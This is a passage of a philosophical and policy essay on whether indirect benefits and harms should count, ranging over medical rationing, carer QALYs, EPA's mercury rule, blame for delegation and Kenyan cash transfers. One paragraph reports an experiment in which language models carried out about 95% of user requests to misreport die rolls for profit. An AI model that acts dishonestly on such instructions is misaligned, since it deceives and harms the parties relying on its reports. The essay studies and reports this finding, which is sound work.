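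One of the two versions of the argument from fairness is that counting indirect benefits favours people who are already well off, such as those with jobs. Du Toit and Millum answer that it sometimes does the opposite. An injured labourer loses more work than an injured office worker, so counting the effect on their families would favour the poorer patient. And if a surgeon is competing for a drug with a millionaire on holiday, choosing the surgeon doesn't add to an existing disadvantage.

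The other version is that equal medical needs deserve equal weight. Du Toit and Millum think the example of the workers misleads us, because the benefits to others are economic and very small for each person. They replace it with a choice between C and D, who will each die without a drug. D has a sick child, E, who will die unless D survives to look after her. Ignoring indirect benefits would mean ignoring E's life. In a second case, D and E each need half a dose, while C needs a whole one. C has no more reason to complain in the first case, where D keeps E alive, than in the second, where the drug does.

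Brock's own view of fairness supports them on this point. He thinks that the surgeon, the surgeon's patient and the rival candidate all have equal claims to be saved, and that the fair solution is probably a lottery weighted by numbers. Such a lottery would give D and E a two-thirds chance and C one third. If E didn't count, C and D would have equal chances. So Brock objects to automatically saving the larger number, but he still counts people whom we can save only by saving someone else. His argument does exclude the employers, because they have no claim to health care.

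Du Toit and Millum argue against the claim about mere means with the example of a sweatshop owner who gives his workers a break only because they then make more clothes. He treats them merely as means even though they benefit, because their benefit plays no part in his decision. In the choice between C and D, by contrast, C's survival counts as much as anyone's. Du Toit and Millum add that leaving out E would fail to treat her as an end.

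A more modest argument excludes only benefits unrelated to a resource's function. In an influenza pandemic, it would let us vaccinate someone who makes the vaccine before someone who runs a laundry, because the vaccine-maker will help prevent more influenza. Du Toit and Millum test this argument with two cases in which D needs a cure for cystic fibrosis and D's child depends on D to survive. The child also has cystic fibrosis in one case, and has a different fatal disease in the other. Favouring D seems no more acceptable in one case than in the other.

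The last argument is that people who agree to donate their organs may assume that hospitals will consider only the patients' own needs. Du Toit and Millum accept that this is a reason to keep to the existing rules, but a government could change the rules and tell donors beforehand. If fewer people then donated, the deaths of patients who could not get an organ would count against the change. Those deaths would be remote effects of the policy, so this objection relies on counting such effects.

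These replies show that indirectness alone is a poor reason to ignore a large benefit to an identifiable person. They don't show that a thousand small gains to employers should outweigh a patient's life, and du Toit and Millum leave that question open.

### Whether only health should count

Persad and du Toit go further in *The Case for Valuing Non-Health and Indirect Benefits*, arguing that health policy should give benefits unrelated to health the same consideration. They discuss a new mother with an infection that antibiotics would cure. Treating her makes her baby less likely to catch it and protects her income. In some hospitals it also spares staff from paying for patients' medicines themselves.

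In another example, spraying pesticide prevents disease at $10,000 per QALY. Spraying combined with environmental improvements costs $12,000 per QALY but also raises farm output, bringing other benefits worth $4,000 for each QALY. The second programme really costs

$12,000 − $4,000 = $8,000 per QALY,

but a service that counts only health would choose the first.

Some people defend the narrower approach as a division of labour between ministries. The political theorist Robert Goodin, whom Brock quotes, describes a health minister who ignores effects outside health because they are "not my department". Persad and du Toit reply with an example in which a health ministry introduces a foreign insect-eating species to reduce malaria, while the environment ministry pays to wipe out the species. Their example shows that somebody needs to compare the two effects, though this could be the cabinet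 rather than the health minister.

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen and Sigurd Lauridsen reject excluding indirect benefits, but they don't treat all such benefits alike. They think we generally shouldn't neglect unemployed patients to give productive ones better treatment, because health care usually does more for a person's opportunities than modest extra income. But they think some interests unrelated to health, such as basic education, matter just as much as health care. On this view, retired patients might keep an equal chance of treatment against workers, while a child who would have to leave school if her parent went untreated could count in the parent's favour.

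### Who should decide how useful a patient is

In 1962, a hospital in Seattle opened the world's first outpatient dialysis centre. It could treat 17 patients, while kidney failure was killing about 10,000 Americans a year. A committee chose among the medically suitable candidates. Du Toit and Millum report that it first excluded everyone over 45 and everyone who couldn't pay. It then considered each person's marital status, dependants, education, income, occupation and past performance, and preferred those it thought most valuable to society. Critics called this an affront to equality.

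The committee's method differs from adding up benefits to identifiable people. Education and income are poor evidence of what others will lose if someone dies, and a rich executive may be easier to replace than a parent. Brock fears that judging people's value to others would also repeat prejudices, for example by undervaluing the unpaid work women do at home. Chappell gives similar reasons for barring emergency doctors from judging their patients' social value, although he is a utilitarian and thinks the benefits themselves matter.

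Brock proposes different rules for different decisions. A parliament dividing money between hospitals and roads should count every kind of benefit, because it would count them all for roads and no patient loses out to another for being less useful. A doctor choosing between two patients should ignore the benefits to employers and the economy, partly because patients need to trust that their doctor considers only their medical needs.

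The cases between these extremes are harder. Treating addiction saves employers a lot of money, which seems to be a fact about the disease rather than a judgement about the patients. But Brock points out that the savings come only from patients of working age, so counting them would also favour programmes for younger addicts over programmes for the elderly. A general rule can thus lead to the same choice a biased doctor would make, even if no one looks at an individual patient.

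### Vaccinating nurses first

Governments give some people priority because they are useful to others. The American influenza plan of 2005 gave first priority to people who make vaccines or treat patients. When COVID-19 vaccines arrived in December 2020, the United States offered the first doses to health workers and residents of care homes. Britain began with care-home residents and their carers, followed by people aged 80 and over and front-line health workers.

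This policy has several grounds. *Drug Shortage and Ethical Issues* sets out values that Ezekiel Emanuel and Govind Persad proposed for allocating scarce treatments. These include instrumental value, which favours people who can reduce harm to others, and reciprocity, which favours people who have already taken on burdens to deal with the crisis. Nurses were also more exposed to the virus than most people, so they had a greater need for protection themselves. Someone who rejected indirect benefits altogether could still have vaccinated many of them early, so the policy is weaker evidence for counting such benefits than it first appears.

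Kamm's account would support it only in part. A nurse who gives vaccinations resembles the runner, because she takes the resource to other people who need it. A nurse who treats heart attacks resembles the doctor, so the benefit to her patients wouldn't count in favour of vaccinating her. Vaccinating only the nurse who gives vaccinations would be hard to defend to someone who had a heart attack that winter.

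### When caring wears the family out

If a health service counts the benefits of a patient's survival to other people, it seems that it must also count the harms. Dixon and Round (2019), in *Caring for Carers*, describe an elderly patient with a life-threatening illness. A treatment would prolong the patient's life but leave them severely disabled, and the strain of caring for them would permanently damage a relative's health.

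Suppose, with invented figures, that the treatment costs £60,000 and gives the patient 2 QALYs, while her daughter loses 0.4 QALYs by caring for her. The cost per QALY is then

counting the patient alone: £60,000 ÷ 2 = £30,000
counting both: £60,000 ÷ 1.6 = £37,500.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends which treatments the health service in England should fund. NICE (2026) raised the cost limits it can use to between £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY. At the upper limit, the mother would be refused the treatment, and would die, only because caring for her would wear out her daughter.

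Many people find it monstrous to refuse a patient treatment to spare a relative the burden of care. But Dixon and Round note that paid care can also make a treatment fail the test, by adding to its cost. If the mother had no family and the service spent £15,000 on nurses, the treatment would again cost £37,500 per QALY. Health services already count the burden of caring for a patient against her when they pay for that care.

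A service can often relieve the carer instead. If £5,000 of paid help would prevent all the harm to the daughter, the whole package costs £65,000 for 2 QALYs, or £32,500 per QALY, which meets the threshold. This doesn't resolve Dixon and Round's case, in which nothing can relieve the strain.

Broome's notion of a claim may help there. The daughter has a claim to help with her health, but it is doubtful that she has a claim to have her mother left untreated. A service could then count the loss to Beth's children and leave out the daughter's exhaustion. It couldn't justify this by saying that one effect is more direct, since both depend on whether the patient survives. It would have to argue that health care should not serve an interest in someone's death, even a real one.

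Researchers have tried to avoid this problem, which *How Does Bereavement Affect the Health-Related Quality of Life of Household Members* calls the "carer QALY trap", by measuring carers' health more carefully. That paper finds that bereavement harms relatives in the short term, but carers later return to the general population's level of health. Allowing for grief doesn't remove the trap, because the patient's longer survival only postpones the grief while adding years of strain. *Understanding the health-related quality of life impacts of caring for children* warns that the problem is worst for children with rare fatal conditions, whose parents carry the heaviest burden.

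*Caring for and Caring about in Economic Evaluation* separates the strain of caring for someone from the benefit of still having a person one cares about. In its three case studies of life-prolonging treatments, the two roughly offset each other, so the predicted effect on carers was small. This makes the trap less common, but a family under enough strain could still fall into it.

Counting carers can also make a patient worse off without anyone refusing treatment. In another of Dixon and Round's examples, one treatment costs £2,100 and gives the patient 0.1 QALYs and the carer 0.01. The alternative combines a cheaper treatment for the patient with separate help for the carer. It costs £2,200 in total and gives the patient 0.09 QALYs and the carer 0.03. The first option costs about £19,100 per QALY and the second about £18,300, so a service seeking the most health for its money would prefer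 the option that does less for the patient.

Patients without families, such as Alan, who lives alone, could lose out as well. Dixon and Round point out that treating everybody's QALYs equally means treating patients unequally, because money will tend to go to those whose relatives stand to gain. Old people often have fewer relatives and friends to care for them, so resources might move towards the young. Du Toit and Millum would answer that ignoring Beth's children is unfair to the children. Both complaints are reasonable, and a weighted lottery would partly meet them, since Alan would keep a chance of treatment.

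### Productivity and family effects in drug decisions

Garau, Shah and colleagues interviewed 13 officials and academics in eight countries for their article *Is the Link Between Health and Wealth Considered in Decision Making?* (2015). They asked whether decisions about funding treatments took account of effects such as patients' return to work. Only Sweden regularly considered such effects. In Australia, Poland and Britain the rules allowed them in a secondary analysis, but this rarely happened. The drug company Eli Lilly paid for the study, and drug companies may be able to charge more if such effects count.

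People interviewed in Australia and Britain worried most about equity. Counting productivity favours patients of working age over children, retired people and those too disabled to work, some of whom are among the worst off. Garau and colleagues reply that higher tax revenue could pay for services that everyone uses, and that treating a retired patient may allow a relative to go back to work.

Ignoring productivity also excludes some people from treatment. *Does productivity influence priority setting?* compares priorities for preventing heart disease with and without counting productivity. Both approaches select mostly the same groups for treatment, but counting productivity excludes old women, while counting only health care costs and benefits excludes young working men.

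Effects on carers' health have gained more acceptance than effects on productivity. Under NICE's methods guide, committees should include health effects on carers where these are relevant. According to *Including carer health-related quality of life in NICE health technology assessments*, companies must show that a condition has a "substantial" effect on carers, but the guide doesn't define the word. *Approaches used to model patient and carer health-related quality of life* examined 111 uses of rare-disease treatments and found that NICE took carers into account for 34 of them. NICE has made it a priority to revise its approach to carers, and work is due to start in 2026/27.

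The wider dispute in 2026 concerns the "value flower", a list of benefits that a task force of health economists proposed for assessing drugs. The list includes productivity and effects on the family. In *Cost-effectiveness, pharmaceutical pricing and the value flower*, Sandman, Henriksson and colleagues (2026) argue that public health services shouldn't count either of these yet. Several countries will pay more per QALY for patients with severe illnesses, and counting productivity would work against that priority. People with mild illnesses miss little work, and people who are dying seldom return to it, so treating moderate illness produces the biggest productivity gains.

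They have a similar worry about families. If a patient is severely ill and her husband has mild back pain from lifting her, adding his gain from her treatment to hers gives his back pain the priority that her illness warrants. They would apply a separate limit to each person's gain.

Their other objection is that money spent on a new drug comes from existing treatments, whose patients have families too. Suppose that a service gets one patient QALY for every £30,000 it spends, and that each one brings a carer 0.2 QALYs as well. A new drug offers exactly the same benefits. If the service leaves its limit at £30,000 per QALY but starts counting carers, the manufacturer can charge £36,000. That money would otherwise have bought

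£36,000 ÷ £30,000 = 1.2 QALYs for patients, and 1.2 × 0.2 = 0.24 for carers,

or 1.44 altogether, while the drug provides 1.2. The service loses health by counting carers only when it looks at new drugs. It can avoid this by counting the carers of existing patients as well, which shows that it really pays £25,000 for each QALY. The highest price for the drug is then 1.2 × £25,000 = £30,000, the same as before.

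## Whether the boundary is drawn on principle or for convenience

A health service that counts carers when it assesses a new drug, but forgets them when it decides what to cut to pay for it, hasn't settled whether effects on carers matter. People in other fields also move the line between effects that count and effects that don't, and an onlooker often can't tell whether they have a reason or have just found a way to the answer they wanted. Four tests can help. A principled boundary

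1. treats good and bad indirect effects alike, or comes with a reason for the difference;
2. is in place before anyone knows which verdict it will give;
3. rests on a reason that holds apart from the cases it helps with;
4. doesn't reward people for arranging to do harm through others.

A boundary that passes may still be in the wrong place, but someone whose boundary fails needs a better argument for it.

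### Why these tests

Suppose, with invented figures, that a new factory brings a town £0.5 million of direct benefits. It also creates £3 million of work for suppliers, whose lorries and chimneys do £4 million of damage. The total depends on which indirect effects count:

none of them: £0.5 million
all of them: £0.5 million + £3 million − £4 million = −£0.5 million
only the good ones: £0.5 million + £3 million = £3.5 million.

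Either of the first two totals could follow from a general view about indirect effects. The last needs a further reason to count suppliers' jobs but not their smoke. Hurka gave a reason of this kind for counting almost every harm of a war but only the benefits connected with its aim.

Fixing the boundary in advance matters because someone who chooses it afterwards can nearly always get the result he wants. Suppose there are five possible boundaries, one for each sense of "direct", and each has an even chance of making a particular act come out permissible. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one boundary permits the act is

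1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97.

Real boundaries overlap, so the true figure would be lower but still well above one half. Williams made a similar complaint, that utilitarians appeal to remote effects that happen to support the respectable answer.

Philosophers can fairly revise a principle after seeing its verdicts, as long as they then apply the new version everywhere, including where they would prefer the old one. Unruh limited the doctrine of doing and allowing after MacAskill and Mogensen had shown what it implied, so Unruh can't go back to the unlimited doctrine just to condemn the arms dealer.

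Requiring an independent reason exposes a different fault. A council might ignore the traffic a new supermarket will bring, on the grounds that drivers decide for themselves whether to drive, but then count the traffic when a football club applies to build a stadium. Football fans also decide for themselves, so the drivers' freedom can't have been the real reason. The council may reply that a football crowd arrives all at once. That difference is relevant, but it concerns congestion, which the council should have weighed for the supermarket too. By contrast, someone who gives remote effects less weight because they are less likely has a reason that applies equally whoever it helps.

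Finally, if a death counted for less when somebody else did the killing, anyone who wanted a rival dead would have a reason to hire help, and the rival would be no safer. The discount would let the wrongdoer reduce what counts against him, which defeats the purpose of a rule meant to restrain him. One can object that wicked people may exploit any rule, as McMahan's blackmailer with the button does, but the blackmailer exploits other people's scruples, not a discount on his own wrongdoing.

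### Mercury and fine particles

In 2012 the US Environmental Protection Agency limited the mercury and other toxic pollutants that coal and oil power plants may release. Plants that comply also release less sulphur dioxide, which helps form fine particles that shorten the lives of people who breathe them. The agency's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Final Mercury and Air Toxics Standards* (2011) estimated the rule's effects for 2016, in 2007 dollars.

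| | Estimate for one year |
|---|---|
| Benefits of less mercury | $4 million to $6 million |
| All benefits with a money value | $37 billion to $90 billion |
| Costs | $9.6 billion |

These figures discount later benefits at 3% a year. At 7%, the mercury benefits fall to between $0.5 million and $1 million and the total to between $33 billion and $81 billion. Most of the total comes from an estimated 4,200 to 11,000 fewer early deaths from fine particles. On the mercury figures alone, the rule costs at least

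$9.6 billion ÷ $6 million = 1,600

times as much as it achieves.

For its mercury figure, EPA counted only children exposed through freshwater fish caught for recreation, and valued the 510 IQ points they would otherwise lose. It put no dollar value on mercury's other effects or on the other toxic pollutants that the rule reduces.

In this dispute, a "direct" benefit is one that comes from reducing the pollutants the rule targets. Judged by the number of causal links, though, mercury's harm is less direct than that of fine particles. Fine particles harm people who breathe them in, while mercury leaves the chimney, settles in a lake, builds up in fish, passes from a mother to her unborn child, and lowers the child's IQ and later earnings.

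The Clean Air Act requires EPA to regulate toxic emissions from these plants if it finds this "appropriate and necessary". In 2015 the Supreme Court held, in *Michigan v. EPA*, that the agency had to consider cost first but could decide how. EPA replied in 2016 with two arguments that regulation was appropriate. Its preferred argument compared the cost with the industry's revenues, investment and prices, and didn't weigh it against benefits. The alternative weighed the cost against all the benefits, 99.9% of which came from pollutants that the rule didn't target.

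EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2020) reversed that conclusion by comparing the cost mainly with the benefits of reducing the targeted pollutants. In a memo from the same year, EPA (2020) calls these benefits "the relevant portion of the analysis" and the rest ancillary. The emission limits stayed in force because a court had ruled in 2008 that EPA can't remove power plants from the list of regulated sources without meeting separate conditions.

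In *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2023), EPA reversed itself again and revoked the 2020 finding. According to its website, the agency weighed the risks that toxic emissions pose to the public, especially the most exposed people, against the cost of reducing those emissions. The supporting documents that EPA (2023) lists include new estimates of the harm mercury does to the heart and the developing brain. This argument concerns the targeted pollutants themselves, so it could succeed without counting the benefits of reducing fine particles.

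EPA tightened the limits in 2024 and repealed the stricter limits in February 2026. The repeal took effect on 27 April 2026, according to J. J. Keller's *EPA repeals stricter Mercury and Air Toxics Standards* (2026). The American Public Power Association says existing coal plants may again release 0.030 pounds of particles per million British thermal units of fuel, instead of 0.010. Harvard Law School's *EPA Weakened Mercury Emissions Standards for Oil- and Coal- Fired Power Plants* (2026) explains that EPA uses this limit as a stand-in for limits on toxic pollutants other than mercury. Plants that burn lignite, a low-grade coal, no longer have to meet the stricter mercury limit that applies to other coal plants. EPA still enforces the 2012 standards.

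The 2020 finding is hard to apply even-handedly. Suppose a mercury filter protected children who eat freshwater fish but released a gas that killed 5,000 people a year. No agency could ignore those deaths on the ground that the gas wasn't the rule's target. EPA therefore needs to explain why untargeted deaths count when a rule causes them but not when it prevents them.

Defenders of the boundary can offer a principled reason for it. Other parts of the Clean Air Act regulate fine particles through their own procedures, and an agency shouldn't use a mercury rule to get round them. Lord Sales and Justice Sotomayor reasoned similarly about which official should deal with the effects of oil. This is a good argument against adopting a mercury rule in order to reduce fine particles. It is a weaker argument for ignoring the particles when asking whether the rule is worth its cost, because without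 the rule thousands of people would die early unless another programme prevented those deaths.

The case for repeal also includes indirect benefits. EPA's fact sheet *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2026) says that the repeal will save power companies $670 million between 2028 and 2037, and that these savings will reach Americans as lower costs for heating, transport, farming and manufacturing. Those benefits depend on what companies do with their savings. The fact sheet also criticises the 2024 rule for not assigning a monetary value to the toxic pollutants it targeted, but gives no such value for the extra pollution that the repeal allows. Because the fact sheet is only a public summary, this is weak evidence about the agency's full analysis.

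None of the findings that compared costs with benefits used a boundary chosen in advance. EPA relied on its 2011 figures in both 2016 and 2020, and anyone could see beforehand that the rule would pass if fine particles counted and fail if they didn't. Uncertainty about the figures made little difference. Even the lowest estimate at the 3% rate is almost four times the cost, since

$37 billion ÷ $9.6 billion ≈ 3.9.

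The choice of boundary therefore decided the result, and that choice changed when a new administration took office. In 2017 EPA asked a court to postpone a case about the 2016 finding so that the administration could review it.

EPA said in 2020 that leaving the earlier finding in place could set a harmful precedent, even though reversing it wouldn't change the limits. Anyone who states a boundary as a precedent accepts that it will also apply to cases whose figures are not yet known. To show that it draws the boundary on principle, EPA could adopt a single rule about untargeted effects for every pollutant and keep to it even if the next set of estimates weighed against the outcome it preferred.

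### Sharing money through someone else

People sometimes have others make selfish choices for them, though nobody in the mercury dispute did this. In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) ran three experiments in which people either decided repeatedly how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients received significantly less through agents, and in many cases close to nothing. Those hiring tended to pick the agents who gave least, so they could be selfish without choosing a selfish split themselves.

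Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, measured how delegating a choice affects blame. They put students in Zurich into groups of four, each with 20 points to divide, at three Swiss francs a point. The decider could give everyone 5 points, or give himself and a deputy 9 each and the two receivers 1 each. He could also leave the choice to the deputy, who gained just as much from the unfair split. One receiver, picked at random, could then spend a point to take away up to seven points from the others.

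| What happened | Points taken from the decider | Points taken from the deputy |
|---|---|---|
| Decider chose the unfair split | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| Decider delegated, deputy chose the unfair split | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| Decider delegated, deputy chose the fair split | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Decider chose the fair split | 0.19 | 0.15 |

When the split was unfair, receivers took about five points in total from the decider and the deputy whether or not the decider had delegated, but delegation moved most of the loss to the deputy. Deciders who delegated could expect 5.93 points after punishment, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split themselves and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one. The share of deciders who delegated was 17% when nobody could punish them and 56% when receivers could. In a version with ten rounds, it rose from 53% in the first half to 66% in the second.

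A decider who delegates does run a smaller risk of harming the receivers, because the deputy may be fair. About 40% of deputies chose the unfair split, so if blame followed risk, a delegating decider should lose about 40% of what he would lose for choosing it himself:

0.4 × 4.27 ≈ 1.71.

What he could actually expect to lose was

0.4 × 1.31 + 0.6 × 0.24 ≈ 0.67.

In another version, the decider could hand the choice to a die that had a 40% chance of picking the unfair split. By the same calculation, he would lose 1.86 points if blame followed risk, and his actual expected loss was 1.53. So deciders who used the die lost nearly as much as the risk would justify, while those who left the choice to a person lost less than half of what it would justify. The receivers faced the same risk either way, and the extra reduction came from having another person make the choice.

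The option to delegate didn't clearly leave the receivers worse off. When receivers could punish, 38% of groups ended with the unfair split if delegation was impossible and 39% if it was possible. When they couldn't punish, the share rose from 65% to 80%, though each of these percentages rests on only about 35 groups. The experiment is therefore better evidence about who gets blamed than about how much harm delegation does.

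People don't escape blame just by having someone else deliver the news. In *Shifting blame*, Garofalo and Rott had either the decision maker or a spokesperson announce how money was split. When a spokesperson announced an unfair split and there was room to shift blame, recipients punished both the spokesperson and the decision maker more often and more heavily. Garofalo and Rott attribute this to how the spokespersons delivered the message.

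### Telling a machine to maximise profit

Someone who delegates to a machine can get a dishonest result without asking any person to be dishonest. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people according to the die rolls they reported, from one cent for a 1 to six cents for a 6. Over ten rolls, an honest person would earn 35 cents on average, and someone who always reported a 6 would earn 60. In the first experiment, 597 people either reported their own rolls or had a simple program report them, which they could instruct in one of three ways.

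| Who reported, and how people instructed the program | Share of people who were honest |
|---|---|
| People reported their own rolls | About 95% |
| They told the program what to report for each roll | About 75% |
| They chose example data for it to learn from | About 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the results among those who did were nearly the same. People cheated most when they could get a false report without explicitly asking for one.

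In later experiments, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for other people or for language models. With the die rolls, they asked for about as much cheating from the models as from humans. The human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money, while the models carried out about 95%. In a version where people reported earnings and paid a 35% tax on them to the Red Cross, the models carried out about 60% of such requests. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the rates may not hold for current ones. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions reduced cheating the most.

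The stakes were a few cents, and in the die-roll task only the researchers, who paid out the money, lost anything. Delegating to machines doesn't always make people behave worse either, as the title of *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* indicates. Its experiment used a game in which a group loses money unless its members together contribute enough. A machine that tends towards generosity may help in that game, but one told to maximise profit won't.

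Under a rule that held people answerable only for harms they specified, someone who turned the dial to "maximize profit" could avoid responsibility by saying that he wanted the money and never intended a false report, much as Bennett's bomber could say that he needed the civilians only to look dead. To prevent this, any discount for other people's choices has to exclude someone who picks, pays or instructs an agent while expecting the agent to do harm. Hart and Honoré's exception for people who act together already covers the man who hires a killer, but it fits less easily someone who hands over the choice without caring how it turns out. He can fairly claim that the harm was only 40% likely, but he shouldn't get a further discount because a person rather than a die brought it about.

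Dropping the discount altogether would also pass the test, but the experiments don't require that. The mugging victim who fights back hasn't arranged for the mugger to attack bystanders and gains nothing from such an attack.

### Cash in Kenya

Even a boundary drawn in good faith can leave out much of an act's effect, and a large trial of cash payments in rural Kenya gives some idea of how much. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) describes the trial, in which a charity gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households in an area of 653 villages. A lottery decided which villages received the money. The researchers also varied how many villages in each neighbourhood received it, to see how the money affected people who got none.

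Recipients spent much of the money locally, shops and other businesses earned more, and households that had received nothing also spent more. Prices hardly rose. The researchers estimated that each dollar given raised local economic activity by about $2.50. This figure measures output and includes the recipients' own spending, so it doesn't mean the gift did two and a half times as much good as it seemed to. But counting only the recipients would have missed a substantial benefit to their neighbours.

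Such a person might also get the effect on recipients wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that the payments raise recipients' yearly spending by $300 and that of their neighbours by $200. A researcher who compares recipients with neighbours will find a gain of

$300 − $200 = $100,

and may conclude that cash does little good. If the neighbours had instead lost $100 through higher prices, the same comparison would show a gain of $400. Measuring the direct effect accurately can therefore require looking at the indirect ones.

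Leaving out indirect effects can also change which programme looks best. Suppose an aid agency can spend the same budget on cash worth $1,000 to each family or on imported goods worth $1,200. If the agency counts only the benefits to recipients, the goods are better. But if the cash also brings $500 to each family's neighbours and the goods bring them nothing, the cash is better, by $1,500 to $1,200.

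The omission is common in health economics. Nymark and Vassall (2020), in *A comprehensive framework for considering additional unintended consequences in economic evaluation*, report that up to two-thirds of cost-effectiveness studies don't consider how to include indirect health effects, even when these may be large. Vaccines, for example, can have both good and bad indirect effects. After Australia began vaccinating girls against human papillomavirus, which causes genital warts, cases of warts also fell sharply among young Indigenous men. In the Spanish region of Navarra, a vaccine against seven strains of pneumococcus led to more disease from strains it didn't cover, until a broader vaccine replaced it. An analyst who counted the protection of unvaccinated men but left out the increase in disease from other strains would overstate the benefits of vaccines.

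Nymark and Vassall offer a checklist of possible effects, internal and external to the patient, and ask analysts to justify what they include and exclude. They don't want every study to include every effect. An analyst who works through such a list before doing the calculations has less room to choose a boundary because of the result it gives.

### What can be said for convenience

People who ignore indirect effects often do so because tracing them takes time, and this can be a perfectly good reason. Suppose, with invented figures, that studying the indirect effects of two programmes would cost a charity £20,000. The study has a 5% chance of changing the charity's choice, and the better choice would be worth £100,000 more. The expected value of the study is

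0.05 × £100,000 = £5,000,

so the charity should save its money. If the programmes were a hundred times larger, the study would be worth £500,000 and the charity should pay for it. A charity can adopt this policy before it knows which programme the policy will favour, and the reason applies just as well to a hospital or a government. Convenience of this sort passes the tests.

Limited knowledge is a reason of the same kind. Where nobody can tell which option the remote effects favour, more study may not help, and bracketing those effects is one way to decide without an answer. Judge Andrews openly acknowledged this sort of limit when he said that courts stop tracing events as a matter of practical politics. Someone who admits that he left an effect out for lack of time or evidence has to reconsider it when he gets more of either, unlike someone who says that the effect never mattered.

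The most serious defence is that distant goods make excellent excuses. Suppose that 100 people each believe that killing one person now will save ten people later, and that five of them are right. If all 100 act, they kill 100 people and save

5 × 10 = 50.

A rule against acting on such beliefs does better than letting each person judge, unless more than ten in every hundred are right. Each person may have evidence that looks good, and none can tell for himself whether he is one of the five who are right. The people most eager to act are also likely to overrate the good it will do.

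This defence supports treating good and bad indirect effects differently, because it gives a reason to distrust a distant good used to justify a present harm. It doesn't justify ignoring distant harms. The engineers whose waste store will leak in 200 years can't use it, because people seeking permission to cause a leak have no reason to exaggerate it. The defence is also weaker when people with no stake in the result have measured the good, as can happen in trials like the one in Kenya.

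In 2020 EPA couldn't have used any of these defences to justify setting the fine particles aside. Nine years earlier it had published its estimate of the deaths the rule would prevent, so it had both the time and the figures. The benefit wasn't remote, because the estimate was for 2016, and the rule did no comparable harm that the benefit might have excused. EPA's position therefore depended on the argument that fine particles belong to a different part of the Clean Air Act.
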